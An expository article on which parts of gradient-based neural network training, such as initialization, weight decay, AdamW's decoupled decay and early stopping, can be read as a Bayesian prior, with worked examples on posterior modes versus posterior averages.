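# What plays the role of the prior in gradient-trained neural networks

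## What a prior is, and what gradient training has instead

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights from examples, and almost all networks in use today are trained by some form of gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on the examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, repeating this many thousands of times. Bayesian inference is an older account of learning from examples, developed in statistics. It starts with a probability distribution over all the candidate answers, called the prior, and reweights it according to how well each candidate explains the data.

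Gradient training contains no such distribution, but random initialization, weight decay, normalization layers, noise and the stopping time all favour some weights over others. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and something in the training procedure must determine which one results. Researchers have called nearly all of these parts of training a prior at some point. Whether the name fits depends on what a prior does in Bayes' rule.

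### Bayes' rule for the weights of a network

Write w for the weights, d of them, and suppose there are n training examples. Bayes' rule reads

p(w | data) = p(data | w) p(w) / p(data).

Here p(w) is the prior, which the modeller fixes before seeing the data. The likelihood p(data | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training outputs. The posterior is p(w | data), on the left-hand side. The denominator, called the evidence, is the same for every w and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

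If the examples are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per example. When the loss is a negative log-probability and L(w) is its mean over the n examples, that sum is −nL(w), so the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) p(w). *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) derives the two usual losses as negative log-probabilities, cross-entropy from the standard model of classification and squared error from regression with Gaussian noise.

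To predict the output y for a new input x, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all weight settings, each with its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat this averaging as what distinguishes the Bayesian approach. Ordinary training keeps a single w, which amounts to replacing the posterior with a spike at that w.

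To see where the prior enters, suppose we fit the line y = w₀ + w₁x to two measurements, both made at x = 1, with values 1 and 3 and noise of variance 1. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the line's height at x = 1, which is w₀ + w₁. The best fit has w₀ + w₁ = 2, so the pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (50, −48) fit equally well. Least squares therefore has no unique answer, and its formula requires the inverse of a matrix that has none. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual fix is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which favours small weights.

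If w₀ and w₁ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior is centred on w₀ = w₁ = 0.8. The two weights are equal because the prior treats them alike, and they sum to 1.6 instead of 2 because the prior pulls both toward zero. Someone who expects nearly flat lines might keep the same prior for the intercept but give the slope a variance of only 0.01. The posterior is then centred on w₀ = 1.32, w₁ = 0.013. At x = 3 the average prediction is 3.2 under the first prior and 1.36 under the second, and there is no way to tell from the two measurements which is better.

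The posterior also represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Under the equal prior, the standard deviation of the line's height is 0.63 at x = 1 and 1.90 at x = 3. Raising w₀ and lowering w₁ by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior variance in that direction equals the prior variance. In general, if two weight settings have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior.

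Large networks are in much the same position as the line. They work well when they are flexible enough to represent almost any solution but have a preference among the solutions that fit equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this combination a soft inductive bias. A prior can supply the preference, but so can a penalty added to the loss, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse.

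### From weights to functions

Nobody cares about the weights of a network for their own sake. Helias and colleagues make this precise by rearranging the averaging formula. Let y be the training outputs and y* the output at a new input. Substituting Bayes' rule into the integral gives

p(y* | y) = p(y, y*) / p(y),

where p(y, y*) is the joint distribution of the outputs when the weights come from the prior. The weight posterior has dropped out. All that prediction requires is the distribution over input-output functions that results from drawing weights at random and reading off what the network computes. That distribution is the prior over functions.

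For the line, the equal Gaussian prior on w₀ and w₁ induces a distribution over straight lines with random slopes and intercepts. It gives no probability to a parabola, so no amount of data could lead to one. For a network, the induced distribution depends on the architecture as well as the weight prior. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) illustrates this with functions sampled from networks of 2, 4 and 8 layers, all with the same Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every weight. A hidden unit adds up one term per input, so under this prior the variance of its total grows with the number of inputs, and further layers can compound the growth. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the resulting functions have extremely large variance in wide or deep networks, and uses the standard fix of dividing the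 weight variance by the number of inputs to the layer.

Many different weight vectors also compute the same function (surveyed by Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). In the simplest case, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the output. A layer of N units has N! such orderings, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of these factorials over the hidden layers as a lower bound for the whole network. One layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. With the tanh activation, flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

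Rescaling matters more for priors because it can change the density of a weight setting without changing the function. The ReLU activation outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the function unchanged. For a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but a Gaussian prior of variance 1 gives the second a density about 2 × 10²¹ times lower, because the squared length of the weight vector is 100.01 instead of 2. The prior over functions combines the contributions of all the weight settings that compute each function,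 so the density at a single setting is a poor guide to how probable its function is.

### Gradient training as a procedure

Training starts from random weights, usually drawn independently from a Gaussian or uniform distribution with mean zero and a variance inversely related to the width of the layer. For ReLU networks, a common choice of variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs. The reasons for this scheme are practical, since the signal fades as it passes through the layers if the weights are too small and blows up if they are too large, and the units in a layer would all learn the same thing if the weights were equal. In a Bayesian reading, the starting weights are a sample from the prior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* describes choosing an initialization scheme as a non-Bayesian procedure that can also be interpreted as choosing a prior. *A simple mean field model of feature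 learning* (2025) goes further and defines its prior by the choice of initialization.

Training then updates the weights w in steps. Computing the gradient on all n examples at each step would take a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random subset, a minibatch. The update is w ← w − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the minibatch gradient. On average g equals the full gradient, but it differs by a random amount at each step, which makes the path of the weights noisy.

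Most recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, since the gradient of the penalty is λw. A Gaussian prior adds a term of the same form to the log posterior, so weight decay is the most familiar candidate for the prior in gradient training. λ sets how narrow the Gaussian is.

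The noise has a Bayesian role too, and the cleanest way to see it is to replace minibatch noise with noise of a known form. Langevin dynamics takes full-gradient steps and adds independent Gaussian noise:

w ← w − η∇[L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²] + √(2ηT) ξ,

where each entry of ξ is a standard normal random number. With small steps and a long enough run, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−L(w)/T) · exp(−λ‖w‖²/2T). The number T is the temperature. Comparing the first factor with the likelihood exp(−nL(w)) shows that exact Bayesian inference has T = 1/n. A distribution with a lower T is a cold posterior. (Many authors, those of the primer included, work with the total loss instead of the mean, and for them the exact value is T = 1.) With the prior held fixed, raising the temperature gives it more weight against the data, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes; if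 the noise goes to zero while the decay stays the same, what remains is ordinary training with a weight penalty.

SGD is only loosely a Langevin sampler. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calls the Langevin update a naive approximation of SGD because it replaces minibatch fluctuations with uncorrelated noise. The size and direction of real minibatch noise depend on the data and the current weights.

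Batch normalization subtracts the minibatch mean from each unit's input and divides by the minibatch standard deviation. Layer normalization does something similar across the units of a layer for a single example. Multiplying the weights that feed either kind of layer by a positive constant scales the inputs, their mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels. These weights are therefore scale-invariant, meaning that only their direction affects the output, not their length. A Bayesian would class normalization layers as part of the model, since they change which functions a given weight prior induces. Weight decay seems to provide a prior on the length of the weights, but it is unclear what such a prior could express a preference about when length has no effect on the output.

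Finally, training sometimes stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a general way to describe the effect of such choices. The method estimates a penalty R such that fully minimizing L + R would produce the same weights as the actual procedure, which trains on the loss L alone. For early stopping in gradient descent, theory gives a quadratic penalty on the weights, and the paper's estimates recover it. In Bayesian terms, a quadratic penalty is again a Gaussian prior, and a shorter run corresponds to a narrower one.

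### Three tests for a prior

In a loose sense, all of this is a prior. The primer cites David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for the view that every supervised learning algorithm includes some implicit prior, because no algorithm can learn without favouring some answers. By that definition, anything that influences the outcome is a prior, so calling weight decay or initialization one adds no information. A prior in Bayes' rule has to meet stricter conditions, and the form of the rule suggests three tests.

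A prior is fixed before the data are seen, so p(w) would be the same if the training examples had been different. The penalties of Rudoler and colleagues need not meet this condition, because their definition allows R to depend on the dataset. Engineers also commonly make the penalty depend on data by trying several values of λ and keeping whichever does best on held-out data. Bayesians do something similar when they tune a prior to maximize the evidence, which the primer distinguishes from Bayesian inference proper.

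A prior multiplies the likelihood, so on the logarithmic scale it adds to −nL(w) a term that depends only on the weights. The line example gives a practical check: if the starting distribution acts as a prior, training must preserve the relative odds of weight settings that fit equally well. The starting distribution is not automatically a prior, because gradient descent moves the weights, and the distribution of end points may not equal the initial distribution times a likelihood.

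The effect of a prior is also independent of the optimizer. Bayes' rule doesn't refer to any algorithm, so two correct ways of computing a posterior must agree, whereas different gradient methods need not reach the same solution. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer changes what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) calls the optimizer itself an "implicit prior" because it determines which of many near-optimal functions training selects, though this nearly contradicts the strict meaning of "prior".

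The effect of weight decay can depend on the optimizer, although weight decay looks independent of it. The optimizer Adam rescales each weight's step according to the history of its gradients. If the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is added to the loss, Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient, so the result differs from shrinking the weights directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a variant, AdamW, separates the shrinking from the rescaling. The same penalty has different effects under SGD and Adam, whereas two exact samplers with the same prior and data would produce the same distribution if run for long enough.

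## Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Weight decay and a Gaussian prior both penalize the squared length of the weight vector. Setting the two penalties equal gives the width of the Gaussian, which depends on the number of training examples as well as on the weight decay coefficient λ.

### Deriving the equivalence

Give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ². The density of the whole vector is

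p(w) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖w‖²/2σ²).

The posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) p(w), so its negative logarithm is

nL(w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + constant,

where the constant collects everything that does not depend on w. The posterior mode is the w that makes this sum smallest. Dividing by n does not move the minimum, and leaves

L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2nσ²).

This is the weight decay objective, L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², if λ = 1/(nσ²), or equivalently

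σ² = 1/(nλ).

We can check this on the line fitted to two measurements at x = 1. There n = 2 and the prior variance was 1, so λ should be 0.5. Setting the gradient of the penalized mean loss to zero gives w₀ + w₁ − 2 + 0.5w₀ = 0 and w₀ + w₁ − 2 + 0.5w₁ = 0. The solution is w₀ = w₁ = 0.8, which matches the centre of the posterior.

It is easy to omit the number of training examples, n, when converting weight decay to a prior variance. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) equates a decay of λ on the averaged loss with a prior variance of 1/λ, which is correct only for the summed loss. For the averaged loss, the variance is 1/(nλ), which is 50,000 times smaller with 50,000 examples.

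The Bayesian reading goes back to around 1990, when Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, interpreted a penalty on network complexity as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights. Soon afterwards, MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* used the idea to choose λ, by picking the σ that maximizes the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For the line, the two measurements average 2. A prior variance of σ² on each weight gives the height at x = 1 a variance of 2σ², and measurement noise adds 0.5 to the variance of the average. The evidence is largest when this total variance equals the square of the observed average, 4, so σ² = 1.75 and λ is about 0.29. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, reported that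 the method also chose decay strengths successfully for classifiers.

Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, reached a matching result without using a prior. They analysed a linear network that learns from a linear "teacher" network whose outputs include random errors. Decay shrinks the weights to zero in directions that no training input constrains, so even a tiny λ selects the smallest weight vector that fits. The λ that minimizes the average error on new inputs is the variance of the teacher's errors divided by its mean squared weight. Krogh and Hertz used a summed squared error. With this λ, dividing their objective by that variance gives nL(w) plus the penalty of a Gaussian prior whose variance is the teacher's mean squared weight. The best decay is therefore the one that a Bayesian who knew the true spread of the weights would choose. For nonlinear networks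 their argument holds only near a solution and for small errors, but decay also helped in a test on learning to pronounce English words. A coefficient of 0.00008 lowered the error of a network with about 8,400 weights, and 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave almost the same curves.

### What typical coefficients imply

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, has n = 50,000 training examples, and a common weight decay coefficient for it is λ = 0.0005. This gives nλ = 25 and a prior variance of σ² = 0.04, so σ = 0.2. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and λ = 0.0001, nλ = 128 and σ is about 0.088.

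The Gaussian implied by weight decay is wider than the one usually used to draw the starting weights. In a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and 64 input channels, each unit sums 576 inputs. The usual starting variance for ReLU networks is 2/576, a standard deviation of about 0.059. On CIFAR-10 the decay implies a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 3.4 times as wide. Drawing the weights from this wider Gaussian would make the variance of each unit's sum 11.5 times larger. The mismatch also varies between layers. With 512 input channels the starting standard deviation drops to 0.021, while a single λ for all layers still implies 0.2. The initialization and the decay imply different Gaussians, so they can't both be the prior.

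If λ stays fixed as n grows, the implied prior narrows, so a fixed λ does not represent a fixed belief about the weights. With λ = 0.0005, σ is 0.63 for 5,000 images, 0.2 for 50,000 and 0.04 for 1.28 million. Keeping σ at 0.2 for the largest set would require lowering λ to about 0.00002. Random cropping and flipping make n ambiguous, because the network rarely receives exactly the same image twice.

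### Conditions for the equivalence

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, training that converges, a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, and weights whose length affects the output.

The formula describes only the minimum of the penalized loss, so it matters whether training converges. A weight that the data do not constrain is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to lose most of its initial value. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 that is 20,000 steps, and with λ = 0.0001 it is 100,000. Momentum speeds this up and a falling learning rate slows it down. If a run stops much earlier, its final weights still depend on their initial values.

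Half the squared error is a negative log-likelihood only if the noise has variance 1. If the noise variance is s², using a decay coefficient λ with half the mean squared error corresponds to a prior variance of σ² = s²/(nλ). For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 100 times smaller than the 1/(nλ) for unit variance. Engineers often exempt biases and normalization parameters from decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with infinite variance, and that is not a probability distribution.

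Scale-invariant weights fail the last condition because shrinking them lowers the penalty without changing the function, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*.

### How Adam breaks the equivalence

Large models rarely use plain gradient descent. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for pretraining language models. Adam and AdamW keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Let aᵢ be the square root of that average for weight i, roughly the typical size of its recent gradients, and let gᵢ be the current gradient of the loss. Leaving out momentum and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Adam with an L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² in the loss makes the update

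wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(gᵢ + λwᵢ)/aᵢ,

while AdamW, with decoupled decay, makes the update

wᵢ ← (1 − ηλ)wᵢ − ηgᵢ/aᵢ.

L2 regularization and decoupled weight decay differ only in whether aᵢ divides the shrinkage. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, which introduced AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved that no L2 coefficient makes the two agree in general. A coefficient λ′ reproduces a decoupled decay of λ only if λ′/aᵢ = λ for every weight, which requires all the aᵢ to be the same.

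The fixed points differ too. Suppose the aᵢ have settled to constant values and the weights have stopped moving on average. With the L2 penalty, aᵢ cancels and the condition is gᵢ + λwᵢ = 0, the same as for plain gradient descent. The corresponding prior still has variance 1/(nλ). With decoupled decay the condition is gᵢ + λaᵢwᵢ = 0, which describes a minimum of

L(w) + (λ/2) Σ aᵢwᵢ².

This is the penalty from a Gaussian prior with a different variance for each weight, σᵢ² = 1/(nλaᵢ).

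The difference can be large. Suppose two weights have the same loss, ½(w − 1)², but minibatch noise makes the typical gradient 10 for one and 0.01 for the other. With λ = 0.1 and n = 100, the L2 penalty brings both weights to 0.91, the correct value for a prior variance of 0.1. Decoupled decay brings the weight with noisy gradients to 0.5, which implies a prior variance of 0.01, and the other to 0.999, which implies a prior variance of 10. Because the losses are identical, this gap comes only from the optimizer's running statistics.

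The problem also appears when the loss is rescaled. Suppose we learn that the measurement noise has a hundredth of the variance we had assumed, which multiplies the negative log-likelihood by 100. A Bayesian would then trust the data more relative to the prior. In AdamW, gᵢ and aᵢ both grow by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays the same and training ends at the same weights. The variance of the implied prior has shrunk by a factor of 100, which cancels the effect of the new information.

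Decoupled decay therefore fails the requirement that a prior be fixed before seeing the data, since the aᵢ come from gradients on the training data. The aᵢ also change throughout training. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the weighted penalty only an approximate description, because true gradient descent on it would also have to differentiate the aᵢ.

The L2 penalty has the right fixed point, but under Adam the strength of the pull toward zero depends on the size of a weight's gradients. The pull is weak for weights with large gradients, which may stay far from the fixed point for the whole run. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the penalty supplies its entire gradient, so Adam's divisor aᵢ is about λ|wᵢ| and λ cancels. The weight then moves toward zero by about η per step, whatever the value of λ.

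In experiments with Adam, the L2 penalty did worse than decoupled decay, even though the penalty has the correct fixed point. Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 over a grid of learning rates and coefficients. With Adam, the best runs with an L2 penalty were no better than those without one, whereas decoupled decay reduced the test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods for SGD, Adam and a second-order optimizer, and decoupled decay did better wherever they differed. *FAdam* (2024) suggests from such results that the L2 penalty may not represent the model's true prior. But these runs do not isolate the effect of the prior, because Adam also changes how fast each weight approaches its fixed point. *FAdam* proposes rescaling the decay in the same way as the gradient while keeping it out of the running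 statistics. By the argument above, this restores the fixed point gᵢ + λwᵢ = 0 and with it the ordinary Gaussian prior.

### A Bayesian derivation of decoupled decay

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derives decoupled decay from a different inference problem. Consider one weight while all the others are training. Its best value depends on the others, so it drifts as they move. Aitchison models the drift of this best value w* as

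w*(t+1) = (1 − η²/2σ²) w*(t) + Gaussian noise of variance η².

Each gradient is a noisy measurement of how far the current weight is from w*. The standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements is the Kalman filter, which alternates between a prediction and a correction. The prediction multiplies the current estimate by 1 − η²/2σ², the factor by which w* is expected to shrink under the model. The correction adds the gradient times the filter's current uncertainty about w*. Like AdamW, the filter rescales the gradient but not the shrinkage. When the gradients are large, the uncertainty approaches η divided by their root mean square, which is Adam's step size.

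Without data, the drift model in this account settles into a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ², because the shrinkage at each step removes as much variance as the noise adds. Aitchison sets σ² to about 0.001 and notes that this agrees with the usual starting variance for a 3 by 3 convolution with about 100 input channels. With η = 0.001, the implied shrinkage is 0.0005 per step. The algorithm then replaces this shrinkage with a free parameter, "to match current best practice", so σ² can no longer be inferred from the decay.

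The filter's prior also differs from the prior with variance σ² = 1/(nλ). It describes how one weight's optimum moves between steps, assuming that the loss is quadratic and that each weight can be treated separately. The filter applies this prior at every update, so more often in a longer run, and its measurements are gradients along a particular training path. Loshchilov and Hutter adopted the argument as a justification for AdamW. It explains why the decay should not be rescaled, but it doesn't give a distribution over whole networks that the data then reweight.

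### How engineers choose λ

If λ represented a belief about the weights, its best value should fall as 1/n and not depend on the batch size or the length of training. Researchers have measured how the best value depends on each of these three quantities.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, rewrite the AdamW update as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−u/λ),

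where u is the rescaled gradient. The weights are then a moving average of −u/λ over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers on between 80,000 and 1.28 million ImageNet pictures and found that the best averaging window, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. Larger datasets have more steps per pass, so the best λ fell roughly as 1/n. A fixed Gaussian prior predicts the same scaling, which means this result cannot tell the two explanations apart. Nor can the effect of network width. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising λ in proportion to width, because the learning rate falls with width, but a prior variance inversely proportional to width would require the same.

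The best weight decay can depend on batch size, which does not appear in Bayes' rule. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a single pass over their data, where the usual default is λ = 0.1. For a model with 610 million weights, the best λ rose in proportion to the batch size over a 32-fold range. The fixed-point formula does not account for this. If minibatch noise dominates the gradients, aᵢ falls as one over the square root of the batch size, so λ would need to grow only as the square root to keep the implied variance constant. In their fitted law, at a fixed learning rate and model size, the best λ also falls as one over the square root of the number of training tokens (the word fragments these models process), more slowly than a fixed prior requires. Tuning λ had a modest effect in these runs, lowering the loss from 2.595 to 2.579 at the smallest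 batch size and making no difference at a batch size of 252.

AdamW is far from the simple case, as applying σ² = 1/(nλ) to one of these runs shows. With 20 tokens per weight, n is about 12 billion, and λ = 0.1 gives σ ≈ 0.00003, hundreds of times smaller than ordinary starting weights. The size of AdamW's weights follows a different rule. If successive updates were independent and had size about 1 before being multiplied by the learning rate η, the variance of the weights would settle at η/(2λ), which depends on η but not on n. For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the standard deviation would be 0.07. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) found that the weight scale of Pythia-70M, a small language model, lagged behind a target proportional to √(η/λ), which moved as the learning rate changed.

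Implementations of weight decay define λ differently. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that Loshchilov and Hutter's original AdamW shrinks the weights by a factor that does not include the learning rate, whereas PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, shrinking the weights by a fraction c per step corresponds to λ = c/η, and so to a prior variance of η/(nc). If c stays constant while the learning rate falls by a factor of 100 during training, the implied prior variance falls by the same factor.

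Varying training length is the most direct test of whether weight decay acts as a fixed prior, because repeating the same examples adds no data. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) tuned the weight decay λ for language models in 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of passes. They used Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole weight matrices. The best λ scaled with dataset size n as n^(−0.87), close to the 1/n of a fixed prior, but it also rose with the number of passes to the power 0.66. For a model with 398 million weights and 100 million tokens, the fitted law gives λ = 0.05 for 2 passes and 0.31 for 32.

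A defender of the Bayesian reading could reply that early stopping acts like a quadratic penalty, so λ must grow to replace that penalty as training continues. That would explain the direction of the trend, but not the opposite trend in Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW experiments on images, where longer runs worked best with less shrinkage per step. They compensated by making the shrinkage inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates.

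## Why the most probable weights are not the Bayesian answer

When weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior, training that converges finds a posterior mode, which is a peak of the posterior density. A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior. Both methods gave the same line in the straight-line example because the posterior was Gaussian, so its peak was also its mean, and because the line's height depended linearly on the weights. A neural network's posterior is not Gaussian and its output is not linear in its weights, so the two predictions can differ.

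### Density and mass in many dimensions

The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in many dimensions the point of highest density has almost no volume around it. Take a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ on each of d weights. The density peaks at w = 0. The weight vectors of length r form a sphere whose surface area grows as r^(d−1), so the probability that a draw has length r is proportional to

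r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2σ²).

When a vector is drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, its most probable length is r = σ√(d−1), which follows from setting the derivative of the length's log density to zero. For d = one million, this is almost exactly 1,000σ, and 99.9% of draws have a length between 997.7σ and 1,002.3σ. The Gaussian's density is e^500,000 times higher at zero than at a typical draw, yet the probability of drawing a vector less than half the typical length is below 10^(−138,000). *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) calls the region that dominates averages the typical set, and this region lies well away from the peak.

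As in the line example, the posterior keeps the prior's variance in every direction the data do not constrain. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks by approximating the posterior near a good solution by a Gaussian. A network with a million weights and one output, trained on 50,000 examples, has at least 950,000 unconstrained directions, so a typical draw from this Gaussian lies about 975σ or more from the peak. Small steps in these directions do not affect the training outputs, but they can affect the outputs on new inputs.

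The mode can be badly wrong even with eight unknowns. MacKay's *Hyperparameters* considers four objects with hidden values, each measured once with noise of standard deviation 1, giving 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The prior for the values is a Gaussian around zero with an unknown standard deviation between 0.1 and 10. Averaging over that standard deviation and then maximizing the density of the values gives reasonable estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4.

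Adding four unmeasured objects provides no information about the first four, so the exact Bayesian predictions for those four stay the same, but their values at the mode shrink to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035. A narrow Gaussian has a high peak, and every extra dimension makes it higher. The unmeasured values can sit at the peak without worsening the fit, and the resulting gain in density outweighs the poor fit to the four measurements. MacKay points out that a network with many useless weights has the same problem. Choosing the prior width by maximizing the evidence avoids it, and gives 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5 with or without the extra objects.

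### One prior, three answers

The mode also depends on how we describe the model. The simplest network with a hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. At the input x = 1 the output is f = ab. Give a and b independent standard normal priors, and suppose that we observe y = 1 with noise of variance 0.5. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

(1 − ab)² + (a² + b²)/2.

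For a given product f = ab, (a² + b²)/2 is smallest when a and b have the same size, and it then equals |f|. The mode therefore minimizes (1 − f)² + |f|, which gives f = 0.5. There are two such modes, one with a and b both about 0.71 and one with both about −0.71.

We could also describe the model by its output f alone, since a and b affect the prediction only through their product. The product of two standard normal variables has density K₀(|f|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that grows without limit, like −log|f|, as f approaches zero. The likelihood at f = 0 is lower than at f = 1 but still positive, so the posterior density is infinite at f = 0, which is therefore the mode. Yet the posterior probability that f is within 0.01 of zero is only 3.4%.

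For a fixed a, the model is linear in b, and the posterior mean of f is a²/(a² + 0.5). Averaging this numerically over the posterior distribution of a gives an overall posterior mean of 0.445. The result is the same whether we integrate over a and b or over f.

The prior and the data are the same in all three calculations, but the answers are 0.5, 0 and 0.445. The peak moves because changing variables stretches some regions and compresses others. If u = g(w), the density of u is the density of w divided by |g′(w)|. A linear g has a constant derivative, so the peak stays in place, but a curved g shifts it. For example, if z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then e^z has its peak at e^(μ−σ²) rather than e^μ, as *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) shows.

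Reparameterization can make any weight setting the mode without changing the model's predictions. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) note in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that replacing each weight w by (w − w₀)³ makes the density infinite at w₀, whatever the data. In a milder example, they replace each weight by its reciprocal, which moves the peak of a standard normal prior from 0 to ±1.41 in terms of the original weight. Fitting a linear model this way no longer favored small coefficients and produced a less smooth curve.

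A change of variables can also improve the mode. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, the prior on p is uniform, and one toss comes up heads. The posterior density of p peaks at 1, which would make heads certain on every toss. The posterior density of the log-odds peaks at p = 2/3, which is also the posterior mean of p. For models whose parameters are probabilities, MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, recommends the corresponding change, from probabilities to the inputs of a softmax.

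All of these changes only rewrite the same prior, but applying the same weight decay to different weights changes it. If we replaced ab with a single weight f and penalized f²/2, the optimum would be f = 2/3. That is the correct posterior mode under a Gaussian prior on f, which expresses a different belief from Gaussian priors on a and b.

### What the mode leaves out

In decision theory, the best estimate depends on the loss function, which sets how heavily each error is penalized. According to *Neural Parameter Estimation with Incomplete Data* (2025), if every guess further than ε from the truth counts as equally wrong, then under mild conditions the best estimate approaches the posterior mode as ε shrinks to zero. This loss is a strange choice for a neural network, because users care about its predictions, and many weight settings give the same ones. If the loss is the squared error of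 the prediction, the best estimate is the posterior mean of the function.

The mode also omits uncertainty. In the product example, the posterior standard deviation of f is 0.55, larger than its mean, but a single pair (a, b) gives a single value of f. In classification, ignoring this spread also changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of a class for some input have posterior mean 10 and standard deviation 5. Using only the mean log-odds gives an error probability of 1 in 22,000, while averaging the probabilities over the posterior gives about 1 in 33. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh show a similar gap for logistic regression and describe the mode as a crude approximation to the Bayesian procedure.

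Volume is harder to see, but it can matter more. Kobialka and colleagues also study the product network with more hidden units. With N units and standard scaling, the output at x = 1 is

f = (a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N)/√N.

The sum must equal √N f, so the smallest penalty that produces an output f is √N|f|. The mode minimizes (1 − f)² + √N|f|. For N = 4 or more, the minimum is at f = 0, where all the weights are zero, so the observation has no effect on the mode. But the prior over f has variance 1 at every width and approaches a Gaussian as N grows, and for N = 100 the posterior mean is about 0.66. No single setting of the weights that produces 0.66 with 100 units has a high density, but there are so many such settings that together they hold most of the probability.

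A posterior can also have several peaks, and a peak's height is a poor indicator of how much probability surrounds it. Training the network repeatedly from different starting points finds several of them. But *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (2026), which covers Bayesian networks for a problem in nuclear physics, warns that this can over-represent peaks that are easy to find but contain little probability.

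In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produces exact posterior samples in the long run. On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of 720 samples gave higher accuracy and likelihood than a single network trained with SGD or an ensemble of 50 such networks. The samples did not cluster around one peak, and a two-dimensional slice through three samples from the same run showed three separate-looking peaks.

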